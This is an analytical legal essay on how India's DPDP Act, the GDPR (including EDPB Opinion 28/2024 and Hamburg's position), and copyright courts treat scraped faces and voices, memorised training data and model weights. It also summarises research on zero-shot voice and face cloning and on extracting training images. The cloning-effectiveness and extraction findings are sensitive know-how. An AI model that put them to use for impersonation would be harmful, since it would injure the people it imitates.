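The act covers a newspaper photograph of a woman at a protest, because she did not ask for it and no law obliged the newspaper to print it. Whether the newspaper must comply is disputed. Government sources said in November 2026 that newsrooms are not data fiduciaries, because the term covers entities such as banks, insurers, telecom operators and online shops, according to The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026). The statutory definition is much wider and covers any person who determines the purpose and means of processing. Legal experts in Business Standard's *DPDP Act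 lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) warn that journalists have no clear exemption. A company that scrapes the photograph decides its own purpose, so the act covers its copy whether or not the newspaper must comply.

The act does not cover a court judgment that describes the teacher's testimony if the law requires the court to publish it. The IT minister relied on this exclusion when he defended the act against the complaint that it weakens the right to information, Lokmat Times reported. The exclusion does not apply if a court voluntarily posts a video of a hearing, so the teacher's voice on that video would have more protection than her words in the written judgment.

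Copies make all four cases harder. A legal news site may clip the court's video, or a gossip site may repost the selfie, and neither has a duty to publish. If the exclusion applies to the information itself, the copy is excluded along with the original; if it applies separately to each publication, the act covers the copy. The wording better fits the first reading, because a reposted selfie is still data that she made public, but no authority has settled the point.

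### Why a scraper cannot sort its data

A crawler collects a file, its address and perhaps a caption, which rarely show whether the person pictured made the picture public. An account in a teacher's name may belong to her, to a fan or to an impostor. Her portrait may be on the school's website because she sent it in or because a colleague took it.

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, complained to the government in August 2025 that AI companies cannot practically check whether people shared all public data voluntarily (Business Today, *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules*, 2025). It added that data published under a legal duty may resurface elsewhere long afterwards (The Week, *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges*, 2025).

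The act offers little help when it is unclear whether a person published her own data. A company that relies on consent must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent, but the act does not specify who must prove that a person published the data herself. It also provides no defence for a company that reasonably but wrongly believed she had. The company's precautions could reduce a penalty, since the Board must consider what it did to mitigate a breach, but they would not make the processing lawful. A developer could use only what individuals post on their own accounts, but people often post pictures of others. To check that the face in a post is the account holder's, the developer would have to run face comparison on everyone.

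According to Law School Policy Review (2026), the act does not cover AI processing that uses only data people have made public themselves. Hardly any web-scale datasets meet that condition. In a typical collection of faces, the act would apply to some files, and the developer could not tell which ones.

### The rules for data that stay inside

When the exclusion does not apply, only one item on the act's list of legitimate uses resembles what a developer does. It lets a company use data that someone has voluntarily given it for a stated purpose, as when a customer gives a pharmacy her phone number to get a receipt. This does not cover scraping the teacher's data, because the teacher gave the scraper nothing. The item on employment may let employers use AI to manage staff, as the International Bar Association article suggests, but it is hard to see how training an image generator on staff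 portraits would serve the purposes of employment.

The remaining legal ground is consent, which must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action. The company must notify people of what data it will process and why, and let them read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. A company that scrapes data about millions of strangers cannot do this.

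India's act is therefore stricter than the GDPR for some data and much looser for the rest. A voice developer in Europe can improve its legal position with opt-outs, checks on uploaded clips and limits on misuse. In India, these safeguards cannot replace missing consent for the fan's recording, and the act does not require them for the selfie. Unlike the European balancing test, India's grounds for using data do not take account of a model's ability to make deepfakes, except that consent covers only the purpose stated in the notice. If the teacher agrees to the use of her recordings for a transcription system, a company cannot rely on that consent to use them for a voice cloner.

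**Biometric data.** The act has no special categories of personal data. This is a step back from the 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, which list biometrics, including facial and voice patterns used for authentication, as sensitive data and require written consent to collect them. India will lose those rules when the DPDP Act's main provisions begin, because they delete section 43A of the Information Technology Act, on which the rules rest. A separate statute will still protect the biometric data that the state collects for Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, but it does not help with pictures scraped from the web. The 2011 rules would not have helped much there either, because they exempted anything freely available in the public domain. Under the DPDP Act, the government still considers sensitivity when it decides which companies are "significant" data fiduciaries, with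 extra duties such as independent audits and impact assessments, and the Board considers it when setting a penalty.

The exclusion may be narrower for biometric data than it first appears. If a company computes an embedding from the teacher's selfie, the resulting numbers are data about her that she never published. Since the section covers data that the person made public, the embedding seems better read as new personal data that needs her consent, though a developer would answer that it only restates what the photograph already shows. A consent requirement would matter a great deal for services that copy a face or voice from a single sample.

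**Research.** None of the act applies to processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics, on two conditions. Nobody may use the data to make a decision specific to the person, and the processing must meet the standards in the Second Schedule of the 2025 Rules (EY, 2025). These include lawful processing and keeping data only as long as the purpose requires (Informist, *Government notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*). The act does not define research or reserve the exemption for universities, so a company could argue that training is research and that a face generator makes no decisions about anyone. This argument is plausible for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory, but much weaker for a commercial product, because the company is then using the data for the product.

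The rights of access and erasure cover only data that a person volunteered or agreed to have processed. Someone whose picture a company took without asking therefore has fewer rights against it than a customer who consented. She can still complain, first to the company and then to the Data Protection Board, that the company had no legal ground for using her data. The Board can impose a penalty of up to 50 crore rupees (500 million, roughly $5 million) for processing without consent. The higher maximum of 250 crore applies to failures of data security. Penalties go to the state, and the act provides no compensation for the person whose data was used.

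**Companies abroad.** The act covers processing outside India only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. Unlike the GDPR, it has no rule covering foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour. It therefore does not apply to a foreign developer that scrapes Indian faces but has no Indian customers. A foreign developer that sells its image generator in India is probably covered, because it trained the model to offer that service. An Indian contractor that labels photographs of people in France for a foreign client is exempt from almost all the act's duties, but it remains responsible for its compliance and for security.

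### A self-posted photograph and an undressing service

Suppose a teacher posts a holiday photograph on her public account. Someone copies it and uploads it to a service, which returns a picture in which she appears naked.

The act does not cover the source photograph because the teacher published it herself, so the service needs no consent under the act to receive, store or analyse it. The act would apply if her sister had posted the photograph without asking, or probably if the teacher had shared it only with a few approved followers.

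The generated image has to be considered separately from the photograph. The act defines personal data as data about an identifiable individual, and anyone who knows the teacher can identify her. The image does not have to be true to count, because the act defines data as a representation of information, facts, concepts or opinions. The service could argue that the act does not apply to the image because it merely adapted a photograph to which the act does not apply. But the exclusion covers what she made public, and she never made this image public. The model generated the body, and the picture purports to reveal something she had not disclosed. On the better reading, the service is processing personal data when it creates and delivers the image, and it has neither consent nor a legitimate use.

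The operator of a service built to undress people in pictures chooses both the purpose and the method, so it would have a poor argument that the user decided everything and it only processed data on the user's behalf. The company behind a general image editor could argue this more credibly. A user who keeps the picture private may fall outside the act altogether, because the exemption for an individual's personal or domestic purposes has no exception for abuse. That exemption would be much harder to claim if the user published the picture.

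Even if the act covers the image, the teacher cannot use its right of erasure, because she never consented. She would have to complain to the service and then to the Board, which can impose a penalty and issue binding directions, presumably including an order to delete the picture. After two penalties against the same company, the Board can also advise the government to block public access to its service. India's rules on synthetic content and its courts' personality-rights cases, which do not depend on who published the source, are likely to help her sooner.

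### The 2027 start date and the empty Board

The teacher could not bring that complaint today. The government is bringing the act into force in three steps, starting in November 2025 with the definitions, the provisions establishing the Board and the power to make rules. The second step, a year later, covered consent managers, registered companies through which people will be able to give and withdraw consent. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported on 14 November that eligible companies could now apply. The third step brings in nearly everything that matters here, including section 3, the grounds for processing, individual rights and penalties. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, gives its date as 13 May 2027, while Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules* gives 14 May.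 The dates differ because the notification is dated 13 November 2025 but appeared in the official gazette a day later. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he wanted to shorten the transition, according to IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, but the 2027 date still stands.

Developers that scrape before then may not be safe afterwards. Storage counts as processing, so a company that still holds the fan's recording in May 2027 will need a legal ground for keeping it. The act's transitional rule covers people who consented before the act began, but not people who were never asked for consent.

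The Board, to which would-be consent managers must apply, has no members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but an official said that the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing number of court decisions that refer litigants to the Board. The act already bars civil courts from hearing matters within the Board's powers, although most of those powers begin only in 2027.

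### Ministers, industry and the scraping question

Ministers have told parliament several times that scrapers need consent. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, first said so in August 2024 and repeated it in February 2025 in a written reply to a question about social media companies. That reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), lists scraping publicly available user data among the activities for which organisations must obtain consent under the DPDP Act. In December 2025 Vaishnaw told the lower house that anyone who uses an Indian citizen's personal data would have to obtain consent, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*.

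These statements are correct for the fan's recording and the press photograph. They are hard to reconcile with section 3(c)(ii) for the selfie, and the parliamentary question was about what users post about themselves. A court would start from the text of the statute, which a minister's answer cannot change. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, an opinion piece by the lawyer Ayush Sahay, concludes that the government's position does not align with the statute. Sahay also finds the minister's other legal basis, section 43 of the Information Technology Act, too broad for the purpose, since it penalises unauthorised access and does not address the scraping of openly visible sites. Section 43 also requires the permission of the computer's owner, so it protects the website more than the person in the picture.

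The Home Ministry has taken nearly the opposite view, telling a parliamentary committee that security agencies gather only publicly available information from social media and that privacy "is never violated", according to The Pioneer's *Social media scraping is safe*. The scraping it described includes images, The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reported. The government therefore has no single position on whether public posts are private data. The ministry's view does not settle what companies may do, because intelligence agencies can have their own exemption under the act.

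IAMAI asked the government to resolve the matter in the industry's favour and, in the interim, to exempt companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models. The government could grant this exemption without going back to parliament, because section 17(5) lets it suspend any provision for any class of data fiduciaries by notification during the act's first five years. Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment dissented from the submission, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*.

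The exemption IAMAI requested would cover fine-tuning as well as large-scale training, and this deserves more attention than it has received. The argument that developers cannot check billions of files makes sense for training on the whole web, but not for fine-tuning on twenty pictures of one woman, where the developer knows exactly whose data it is using.

The government has not granted the exemption or ruled it out. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws rather than a new AI statute. They leave the research exemption and the scope of the exemptions for training on public personal data for further review. Official activity in 2026 has mostly concerned other matters. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an order under the act on data audits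 and on consent for children and people with disabilities. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) describes a handbook on sharing data for AI training, which the ministry launched in October. The handbook is for organisations that agree to share data and does not set out what scrapers may take without agreement.

Any amendment is more likely to come from the dispute over journalism. The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 publishers, has challenged the act in the Supreme Court, objecting to the lack of an exemption for journalism and to the government's power to demand information from companies. On 27 October the court declined to suspend the law before hearing the government and listed the case for 17 November (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging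 data protection law*). Vaishnaw denied that the act restricts the press, but the government said it was open to amending the act (Kumar, 2026, *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*).

### The constitutional objection

Critics of the exclusion also appeal to the constitution. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right. An intrusion on it needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. According to the leading opinion, people do not give up their privacy merely by being in a public place.

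On this view, the exclusion is disproportionate because it treats every use of public data alike. NALSAR Tech Law Forum cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook data, to show how information that people disclose in one setting can be used for unrelated purposes. The legislature could have chosen a milder exclusion, such as one that waived consent for public data but kept the duties on security and purpose. Law School Policy Review makes a related criticism, that the framework regulates least where AI systems can most easily collect and reuse personal data.

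The main difficulty for the critics is that the *Puttaswamy* test concerns intrusions, whereas section 3(c)(ii) authorises none and only withholds a statutory protection against companies. Legislatures usually have wide discretion over how far to regulate private conduct. The critics have some support in *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), where a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can also enforce the right to life and liberty, the source of the privacy right, against private parties. Even so, a court that accepted the argument might leave the section in place and let the teacher sue the company directly for violating her privacy.

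The objection is stronger when the state does the scraping. If police collect the teacher's selfies, that may be an intrusion that needs a basis in law, and a statute that does not apply to them cannot provide one.

### Public data in Singapore and California

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act has a milder exemption for public data. Organisations may collect and use publicly available data without consent, but they keep their other duties, including the duty to use data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Data counts as publicly available if the public can generally get it, and this includes what people can observe at an event open to the public. The Indian act covers the fan's recording because the teacher did not post it, but Singapore's act would not require consent for it. The undressing service would still break Singapore's law, even if it used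 a photograph the teacher had posted herself, because no reasonable person would consider its purpose appropriate.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies only to larger businesses, is closer to India's act because it excludes public information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media and what people have made public themselves, so it would apply to the press photograph as well as the selfie. It also addresses the verification problem that IAMAI raises, because a business needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the information was lawfully public. But it does not cover biometric information that a business collects about someone without her knowledge. A company in California that computes a faceprint from the teacher's selfie without telling her therefore cannot rely on her having posted it. In India, the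 same point depends on an untested reading of section 3(c)(ii).

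## Whether a trained model contains personal data

After training a model, a developer can delete a music teacher's portrait and interview that it scraped but keep the weights, a file of numbers in which nobody can locate her. If the weights contain personal data about her, storing, publishing or running the file counts as processing under the GDPR. Whoever does so needs a legal ground and must answer her requests, including a request for erasure. If the weights contain no personal data, the GDPR still governs the scraping and the pictures the model later produces, but companies can share the file like any other software.

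### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB notes that a model's parameters can "absorb" information about people even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB therefore considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is only an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract their personal data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

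Some models cannot count as anonymous because their purpose is to supply information about someone in the training data. The EDPB's first example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. By the same logic, an add-on trained on the teacher's thirty photographs is personal data about her. The same is presumably true of the thousands of downloadable model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face that depict identifiable people.

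For other models, the authority decides case by case, and the developer must supply the evidence. The EDPB suggests that authorities examine how the developer chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether its training method limits what the model learns from any one example, as differential privacy does by adding a measured amount of noise during training. The developer should also attack its own model, for instance by trying to make it repeat training data or by testing whether an outsider could tell that a particular file was in the training set. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists those attacks. The developer should record who ran the tests, when, how and with what results.

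Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so the European Data Protection Board expects authorities to test a public model differently from one that only employees can use. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it can find, without first extracting a face from the model, that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

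### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg reached nearly the opposite conclusion for language models. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that storing a language model is not processing, because the model contains no personal data. It concludes that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model behind it.

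Hamburg's main reason is technical. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words, and learns how likely they are to follow one another. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. Hamburg considers this a fact about language. In the cases where the Court of Justice found personal data, such as those on IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, the information pointed to a particular person or something belonging to them. Hamburg finds no such targeted association in the weights. The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

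Hamburg also had to explain why language models sometimes repeat names and addresses from their training data. It argued that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence. It also argued that deliberate extraction takes so much expertise, time and money that it may not count as a reasonably likely means of identification, and that it might break German law on unauthorised access to data. Hamburg knew of an experiment that had extracted personal information with about $200 of queries, but objected that the figure left out the researchers' expertise and the nine terabytes of text they used to check the results.

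The finding was controversial from the start, as Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported. Germany's own federal data protection authority wrote that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI (2025)). The legal scholars Michael Veale and Lilian Edwards and the computer scientist Reuben Binns had argued in 2018 that a model may itself count as personal data if outsiders can reconstruct training examples or detect who was in the training set.

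The token argument seems the weaker part of Hamburg's case. A text file also consists of characters that mean nothing individually, and what matters is whether the whole yields information about someone. The Court of Justice has held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, which is broader than the targeted association Hamburg requires. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

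Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. The legal test does depend on what means people are reasonably likely to use, and extraction from a well-defended chatbot can be laborious. But once someone has found a prompt that works, anyone can type it, and the effort falls sharply. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position that accounts for this. It describes the prompt as the key to identification, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to use the identifying prompt in a given application.

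The Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* gives this approach some support. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. The same weights could then be personal data for one company and not for another. This distinction would rarely matter for a film star's face, since the key to identifying her is her name, which is public.

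### How often models reproduce what they learned from

Hamburg considered only language models. In the best-known test of image generators, from 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most frequently repeated pictures in the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 images from each. If a caption kept producing nearly the same image, they treated that image as probably memorised and compared it with the original. They found 109 near copies among the 175 million generated images, and more than half of these were photographs of a recognisable person.

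Even among the pictures most likely to be stored, the researchers recovered about three in 10,000. Most of these had appeared at least a hundred times in the training set. This test covered only repeated pictures, so it cannot show that rare ones are safe. The researchers therefore also tried the pictures least like the rest of the data. They recovered three of the 500 most unusual pictures, each of which had appeared only once, from Google's Imagen, but none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion. Repetition seems to matter most, and rarity can matter in some models.

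A model's design also affects how easily its training data can be recovered. In 2025, Antoni Kowalczuk and colleagues studied image generators that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They extracted 698 training pictures from one such model, VAR, which had learned from about 1.3 million. They used the training set to choose promising candidates and gave the model the first few pieces of each picture, so an outsider without the data could not repeat the attack in the same way. They also tested whether they could tell training pictures from others. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other pictures, they identified 86% of the training pictures, compared with 6% for diffusion models. The EDPB lists this kind of test among those a developer should run, and switching to the newer design could make a developer's claim of anonymity harder to defend.

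Tony Bonnaire and colleagues explained in 2025 why diffusion models trained on large datasets copy so little. They trained models on photographs of celebrities' faces and found that the models learned to draw convincing new faces fairly early, and began to copy individual photographs only if training continued much longer. The training time before copying began grew in direct proportion to the number of photographs. This is reassuring for the teacher if her thirty photographs are among billions, but less so if someone fine-tunes a model on those thirty alone, since copying begins when the dataset is small and training is long.

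Speech has received less attention, and much of the work concerns systems that transcribe it. In 2022, Ehsan Amid and colleagues covered names in training recordings with noise and had a speech recogniser transcribe the result. The recogniser filled the gap with the correct name 11.8% of the time and with some name from the training set 55.2% of the time. The experiment recovered words rather than voices, and no obvious prompt would make a generator like ZONOS3-Mini, which was trained without speakers' names, reproduce the teacher's voice. Someone would have to generate a great many voices and compare each with a real recording of her, so extraction is unlikely. A widely copied speech or audiobook passage may be easier to recover because its words can serve as the prompt.

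### A stored photograph and a new picture of the same face

Carlini and colleagues looked for stored photographs, and Verma and colleagues looked for recognisable faces in new pictures. A model can produce either without the other. If hundreds of websites have used the same stock photograph of an unknown woman, a model may reproduce her in exactly that pose but be unable to draw her in any other. If the model was trained on thousands of different photographs of a film star, it may generate a convincing picture of her on a beach she never visited, even if it can't reproduce any of those photographs.

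The EDPB's test covers both women. Before an authority accepts that a model is anonymous, the EDPB wants evidence that the model's outputs do not relate to people whose data the developer used in training. Inaccurate data that the model infers about them also counts. A new picture of the film star relates to her as much as an old one does, so an image generator that draws celebrities when users type their names is very hard to call anonymous, even if its developer has thoroughly prevented copying.

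The wording of the test could cover too much. Suppose the teacher's interview was among the training recordings and a user uploads a clip of her to a voice generator. The output relates to her, and she was in the training data, but its resemblance to her voice came from the clip. The sensible reading is that the test covers only information that someone obtains from the model. Otherwise every voice cloner would contain the personal data of everyone in its training set, even if it had retained nothing about them.

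Many faces that models generate do not relate to any real person. In 2024, Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 100,000 face photographs. Starting from the same random noise, the two models generated almost identical faces. Because the sets had no photograph in common, those faces could not have depended much on any one photograph. This is the best evidence for Hamburg's idea that training can produce general patterns with no link to a person, although it shows only that a model can work this way, not that a particular commercial model does.

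### Copyright courts on whether weights hold copies

Copyright courts have had to decide a related question, whether a model's weights can contain copies of protected works. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided that they can, in a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, and the chatbot returned altered versions of the lyrics. The court held in its published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), that comparing those answers with the originals was enough to establish that the model had memorised the songs.

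The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025), and that it did not matter how memorisation works in detail. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that it also did not matter that the model holds the words only as probability values spread over many parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that a model does not contain a text's content once the text is broken into fragments. The judgment also records that researchers can detect memorised output without the training data, by measuring the probability the model assigns to each word. That weakens Hamburg's claim that an attacker must have the original dataset. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

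The Munich court extended its approach to sound in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the American music generator Suno (LG München I (2026)). It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Such files contain a copy of the original even though they discard part of it and cannot restore it completely. The comparison therefore answers another of Hamburg's points, that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can restore the training data completely.

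The High Court in London reached the opposite result a week before the first Munich judgment. The picture agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the UK. The judge found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Mondaq's *Getty Fails in the UK Courts in Its Secondary Copyright Infringement Claims*). But both sides had agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training pictures, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The court therefore did not have to weigh evidence such as the 109 near copies, which came from an early version of the same family of models, and its ruling is little help in establishing what the weights contain.

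Getty's appeal may not settle that either. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)), and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the main issue is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy itself, as Getty argues it is enough that making the weights would have infringed copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable for responses by its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright, but that opinion concerns outputs.

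None of these rulings binds a data protection authority, and the legal tests differ. Copyright requires a recognisable part of a particular work, while the GDPR requires only information about a person. A model that can draw the film star but has stored none of her photographs might therefore hold personal data without holding a copy of any work. The Munich reasoning still helps the teacher, because if simple prompts could make a model return her school portrait, a company would struggle to argue that storing the portrait in pieces meant the model did not contain it.

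### California's definition, and India's silence

An amendment to California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company can therefore no longer avoid the act just by arguing that its model contains only numbers.

Under the amendment, such a system can contain personal information, but the amendment gives no test for deciding when one does. A chatbot that searches the web can output someone's address without holding it in its weights. A voice generator can output speech in the teacher's voice because a user has just uploaded a clip of it. If being able to produce the output were enough, the generator would contain personal information about everyone whose voice can be recorded, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.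 The act's exclusion of public information still applies, so a selfie the teacher posted openly may fall outside the act both on the web and in a model's weights.

India's act has no equivalent provision. Its definition of data covers representations that machines can process, which is broad enough to include model weights, but whether weights contain personal data matters less in India. The right to erasure does not extend to scraped data, so the teacher could not use it even if the weights contained her data. A finding that they did would matter more to the company, which might then need her consent to keep the file.

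### What unlawful training means for later use

An authority may find that a developer had no legal ground for training on scraped portraits, perhaps because the developer failed the legitimate interest test. The EDPB sets out three scenarios for what then happens to the model, which differ in who is using the model and whether it still contains personal data.

In the first, the model retains personal data and the developer itself puts it into service. An authority's order about the training would in principle apply to the service too, because a developer that must delete someone's data cannot go on using them. Without such an order, how the unlawful training affects the service depends on the circumstances. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the authority should count the unlawful training against it in the balancing test, partly because people would not expect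 the use to continue. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

In the second case, the model retains personal data and another company deploys it. That company must show that its own processing is lawful, and the EDPB expects it to have checked where the data came from and whether a court or an authority had found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. A start-up that builds a portrait app on a downloaded model would have to look into the model's history and take account of any published ruling against its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. Hamburg's data protection authority would not require the start-up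 to make these checks, because it considers a breach during training to be the developer's responsibility alone.

In the third case, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. If the developer can demonstrate this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. The GDPR does apply to pictures or recordings that users later upload, but the breach during training does not make processing them unlawful.

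This outcome strongly favours developers of voice generators. A developer could scrape millions of hours of speech without a legal ground, remove duplicates, train carefully and show that nobody can recover any speaker from the weights. The model could still copy a voice from a short clip, because that ability does not depend on storing anyone in particular. The teacher would have no claim to the file, even though her interview helped to build it. According to the EDPB, authorities can still act against the unlawful training itself, with measures that include, where proportionate, an order to erase the model.

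## What a model can still do without a person's data

Suppose every developer had accepted the music teacher's objection and left her thirty photographs and her interview out of its training data, and had done the same for everyone else who objected. Nobody would need to argue about legitimate interest in her case, or about whether the weights contain anything of hers. But a user with one portrait and a short clip of her could still make a model imitate her face and voice. Researchers have measured how well such imitations work.

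### One person among two billion pictures

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on 2.3 billion captioned pictures. Two hundred photographs of one person are about one in ten million of those pictures, and the teacher's thirty photographs are about one in 77 million.

Leaving out one person's data can matter a great deal to that person, even though it is a tiny share of the training set. When Verma and colleagues scored how closely generated faces resembled the real ones, people with few training pictures scored near 0 and the most photographed celebrities reached about 0.5. They estimated that a model needs 234 pictures of a politician to imitate his face. If a developer left out a hundred of a politician's 300 pictures, the model would probably not produce his face when users typed his name. Leaving out a photograph also prevents the model from memorising it.

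A model's general ability to draw faces would hardly change without one person's data, as research on pairs of models trained on separate photographs suggests. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found that with up to 100 pictures each, the models reproduced their own training photographs, while with 100,000 they drew nearly identical new faces that did not resemble the pictures in either set. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, repeated the experiment with 2,048 pictures per model and checked the results throughout training. The two models drew nearly identical faces until each began to copy its own photographs.

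Data can therefore influence a model in two ways. The individual influence of the teacher's pictures is what would change if a developer left out only hers, and the collective influence of many people's pictures is what would change if the developer left out all of them. Drawing a named person depends on that person's individual influence, while the general ability to draw faces depends on collective influence. The paired models suggest that a developer could replace everyone in the dataset without losing this general ability, as long as there were enough replacements. Both studies used small pictures of celebrities' faces, so the figure of 100,000 is a poor guide to what a commercial generator needs. But a right to object belongs to one person, so using it removes only that person's influence.

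### Copying a voice or face that was not in the training data

To imitate a stranger's voice, a system must identify what distinguishes one voice from another and speak in a given voice. It can learn both skills from recordings of other people. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, trained a separate network for each skill. The first, a speaker encoder, learned from 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people to compute embeddings that tell voices apart. The second learned from about 1,200 speakers in another dataset to turn text and an embedding into speech. Given a few seconds of a stranger's voice, the encoder computes an embedding, and the speech network uses it to imitate that voice without any change to either network's weights.

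Many newer systems use the clip as an audio prompt. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, a speech generator that converts sound into a sequence of symbols and continues it, as a language model continues a text. The speaker seldom changes halfway through a short recording, so the most likely continuation of the teacher's clip is more speech in her voice.

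Face generators that work from a reference picture also learn to do so from pictures of other people. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images, which in some systems include several pictures of each person. The trained model can make portraits of a new person within seconds, according to *HiFi-Portrait* (2025). Newer systems often combine several photographs of that person, because one photograph shows a face from only one angle.

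People once had some protection from voice imitation if their recordings were not in the training data. In 2018, Jia and colleagues asked listeners to rate how similar generated voices were to the real speakers' voices, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for speakers in the training data and 3.28 for speakers who were not. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. In 2023, VALL-E's developers tested the system on 108 speakers, none of whom were in its training data. VALL-E imitated their voices more closely than YourTTS, an earlier system that had trained on 97 of them. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on a speaker, but it does show that a better system can more than make up for not having a person's data.

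### How close the imitations are

Developers usually score likeness with a speaker-verification network, which computes an embedding for the reference clip and another for the generated speech. The score is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and can be near 0 for unrelated voices. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports 0.700 for English and 0.765 for Chinese on a common test with 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese samples, using a single reference clip per sample. The English speech was also easy to understand, as a speech recogniser got about 1.5% of the words wrong. Giving the model a transcript of the clip and letting it continue the recording raised the English score to 0.715. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise found slightly lower similarity when its model could not continue from the clip.

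These scores are hard to interpret. A score of 0.7 does not mean two voices are 70% alike, and different networks give different scores to the voices of two strangers. The English test clips come from Common Voice, a public collection, so some developers may have trained on the same speakers.

Listeners provide a better measure. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. The speakers were ordinary Americans who had recorded themselves for a research dataset, so the service is unlikely to have trained on them. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener said "same" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice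 with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people whom the researchers had matched for similarity.

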